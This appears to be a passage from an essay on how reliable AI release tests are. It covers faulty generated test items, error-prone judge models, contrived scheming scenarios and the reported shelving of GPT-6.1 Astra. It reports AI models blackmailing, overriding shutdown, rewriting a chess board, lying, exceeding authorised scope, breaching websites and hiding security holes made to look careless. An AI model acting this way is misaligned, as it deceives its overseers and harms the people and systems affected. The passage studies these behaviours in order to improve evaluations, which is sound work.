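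The company can partly offset this by treating careless failures differently from concealed ones. An honest assistant may leave a security hole through carelessness, but it has no reason to hide the hole and lie about it. So a tester could tolerate four careless holes but no concealed ones, though a strategic model would then try to make its holes look careless.

### Faulty questions

So far, every failure has been the assistant's own fault. Generated tests add failures that belong to the test.

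In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) measured how many generated questions are sound. In their system, language models write questions about a set of documents and quote the passages that support the answers. A program discards questions whose quotations don't match the source, then merges near-duplicates. Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 questions from 26 models, and each question received three ratings. About 85% were valid, meaning that most raters found them clear, sensible and answerable from the source.

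The best generator, o3-mini, reached 96% validity, but its questions lacked variety and were often routine. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, but a somewhat smaller share of them were valid. This is a problem for unbounded testing, because the generator is supposed to keep finding situations that nobody has thought of, and those may be where it most often writes invalid questions.

These generators date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But even if 96% of questions are valid, a run of 10,000 contains 400 invalid ones. If only one in ten of those causes a failure, the honest assistant gets 40 undeserved failures, well over the cutoff of five. A tester who wants to detect one error in 1,000 needs a generator that makes errors much less often than that.

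A faulty test can still rank models correctly even when its faults make a pass mark unreliable. Shashidhar and colleagues also recreated seven subjects of MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from a few Wikipedia pages each. The models ranked in the same order as on the original questions but scored lower. The researchers conclude that the new questions are harder, although faulty questions would also lower scores. Either way, models that passed the original test could fail the new one if the pass mark stayed the same.

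A clear, answerable question can still have the wrong answer in its key. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had the model Llama 4 Maverick rate generated answers for correctness from 1 to 10 using the source passage, while people made only spot checks. Answers from reasonably large models averaged above 9.5, and those from small models scored noticeably lower. An average of 9.5 could mean that nearly every answer has a trivial flaw or that one in 18 is completely wrong.

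Faulty items also make up a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 1% of items mark every correct answer as wrong, and a strong model gets 0.1% of the others wrong. About 91% of its recorded failures then come from faulty items. This helps explain why OpenAI found serious faults in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, since it had picked the ones that its model kept failing.

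### When the right answer loses

Errors in an answer key can favour the wrong system, as well as adding noise. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and the pass mark is 99%, a model that always gives the true answer scores 98% on average, which is below the pass mark. A model that has learned to predict the key's answers, including its mistakes, scores 100%.

The truthful model has a 40% chance of passing a test of 100 questions, because it may get no more than one bad question, but practically no chance of passing a test of 10,000. The other model passes both tests. Adding questions makes the wrong verdict more certain, and if a developer trains on the same questions, the training also rewards the wrong behaviour.

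This works only if the mistakes in the answer key are predictable, because the second model can't learn anything from random ones. But a generator that gets some point of chemistry wrong will probably make the same mistake in every question that involves it.

### Mistaken judges

Tests of conduct usually have no answer key, so the verdict depends on a judge. In the Petri experiments by Slater and colleagues, three judge models scored every audit. Their agreement on the target's behaviour was moderate, between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

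The scoring scheme also mattered. In the repeat of the reward-hacking experiment with Anthropic's seed instructions, real code usually lowered the 1-to-10 scores. When the judges graded the same audits yes or no, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Judges can also err in the target's favour. In one audit, the auditor wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which left nothing to review, and the target received the best possible score.

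Three models can agree because they share a misreading, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Slater and colleagues collected no human judgements to compare with, so their judges' error rate is unknown.

Even a small error rate would matter when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches every real case but also flags 1% of innocent conversations. If a system misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, the judge will flag about 101 of them, of which 100 are innocent. The system will appear to misbehave about a hundred times as often as it does. Requiring a second judge to agree would cut the false alarms from 100 to about one if the two judges made independent mistakes, but judges trained on similar text probably make many of the same ones.

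### Scenarios that push for the answer

A test can also cause the misbehaviour it detects. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), makes this criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. It compares the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. That research lost its funding after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

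Summerfield and colleagues complain that many studies treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a finding. Language models are partly random and sometimes misread their instructions, so even an innocent model will sometimes behave imperfectly. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as hacking, but they object that the study also defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

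They also object to scenarios that leave the model little choice. In a well-known experiment, a model playing a company's assistant learns that an employee is having an affair and can use this to blackmail him. The experimenters had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the result shows what models can do, but say it is weak evidence of how often they would do it in a less contrived situation.

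One proposed control keeps the conflict but changes the scenario. Some models that were told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down sometimes overrode the shutdown. A model might waver just as much if it were told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better. If so, the shutdown result is about contradictory instructions rather than self-preservation.

Defenders of this research accept much of the criticism, especially the need for controls when the aim is to estimate how often a model will misbehave. But they point out that some experiments are meant to find counterexamples. If a developer claims that its model always follows its rules, a single violation refutes the claim, even in a strange scenario and without a control. The blackmail experiment was a stress test of this sort, and its designers presented it as one.

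That is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't make them release tests, for which the company has to decide which situations count. People who disagree about contrived scenarios are often disagreeing about what the requirement should be. Suppose an assistant blackmails someone in a test situation that never arises in ordinary office work. Failing it is a false rejection if the requirement is only that it won't blackmail anyone in ordinary office work, but correct if the requirement is that it never blackmails anyone.

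The criticism has held up in later reviews. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) repeats the objection that such experiments may show an ability to scheme rather than a tendency to do so. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of behaviours such as deception and self-preservation, and gave none a high mark for how well its findings carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

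Failures in artificial tests should still be taken seriously. Uuk and colleagues note that for the most dangerous behaviours, a fully realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly, so an artificial one may be the only option. The studies they graded also cover models only up to mid-2025. Since then, Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems, and a contrived story about an affair cannot explain those break-ins.

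### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions.

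Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra had scores on ARC-AGI-3 by December, so the cancellation may have only delayed that progress for customers by a few months.

The comparison with the predecessor is some evidence that the rejection was correct. If both models took the same tests, any faulty items and mistaken judges probably affected both, and GPT-6.1 Astra still did worse. But a model that works longer without help has more opportunities to overstep, so it may have failed more often per task without being more likely to overstep at each step. And if testers developed their scenarios by probing GPT-6.1 Astra itself, it was at the same disadvantage as the models that people set out to fool in Adversarial NLI.

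*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain describing the difficulty as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. A model that stops to ask at every obstacle would do very well on a test of scope but be of little use. Whether some of the failures were misconduct or initiative depends on where OpenAI drew the line.

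To check the verdict, outsiders would need the failure rates, the pass mark, the transcripts and an estimate of how often the judges were wrong. They would also want to test the model themselves, which they can't do if nobody outside the company can use it.

Companies also get far more feedback about the bad models they accept than about the good ones they reject, so they may not notice if their tests become too strict. A bad model's faults tend to show after release. Kobie lists several incidents that OpenAI had admitted by the time of writing, including breaches by its agents of an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. If a company shelves a good model, there is no record of it behaving well in use, because it was never used.

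### Weighing the two errors

How strict a test should be depends on how bad each error is. In the earlier example of the honest and careless assistants and the 10,000 tests, suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it has the careless one. If releasing the careless assistant is as bad as rejecting the honest one, the company minimises its expected loss by rejecting an assistant that fails five or more tests. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad, it should reject at three failures. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the company should reject at the first failure, even though an honest assistant would then be rejected 63% of the time.

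A rule that looks far too harsh for a tool that sorts email may be reasonable for one that controls a power station. A company might also need different rules for different behaviours of the same model, such as a strict rule for breaking into other people's systems and a looser one for writing clumsy code.

Retesting reduces both errors, and a generator makes it easy by supplying fresh items each time. Suppose the company sets the cutoff at three and rejects an assistant only if it fails two separate runs of 10,000 tests. It then rejects the honest assistant about 0.6% of the time and accepts the careless one about as often. The company has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because a developer who can keep retrying has a better chance of getting a careless assistant accepted. With a cutoff of five, a careless assistant has only a 3% chance of passing each run, but about an even chance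 of passing at least once in 24 runs.

Retesting corrects only failures caused by chance. A generator with a faulty answer key, or a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply, will fail the same honest system again. Someone has to read the failures to find these errors. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 101 conversations out of 10,000. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about a working day and find that only one was a real failure.

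Reviewers who read only the failures will make the test more lenient, because they can overturn undeserved failures but can't find the ones the judge missed. They should also read a random sample of the passes. They need to decide in advance what counts as an excuse, because a reviewer who wants to ship the model can see almost any failure as a misunderstanding.

A company can give some people access to a model without releasing it to everyone. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even before internal use, so it already makes separate decisions about access for its own staff and for the public. Kobie mentions that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public but gave approved organisations access. A false rejection does less harm under limited access, because some people still get to use the model. Limited access also produces a record of how the model behaves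 in use, which can show that the test was wrong.
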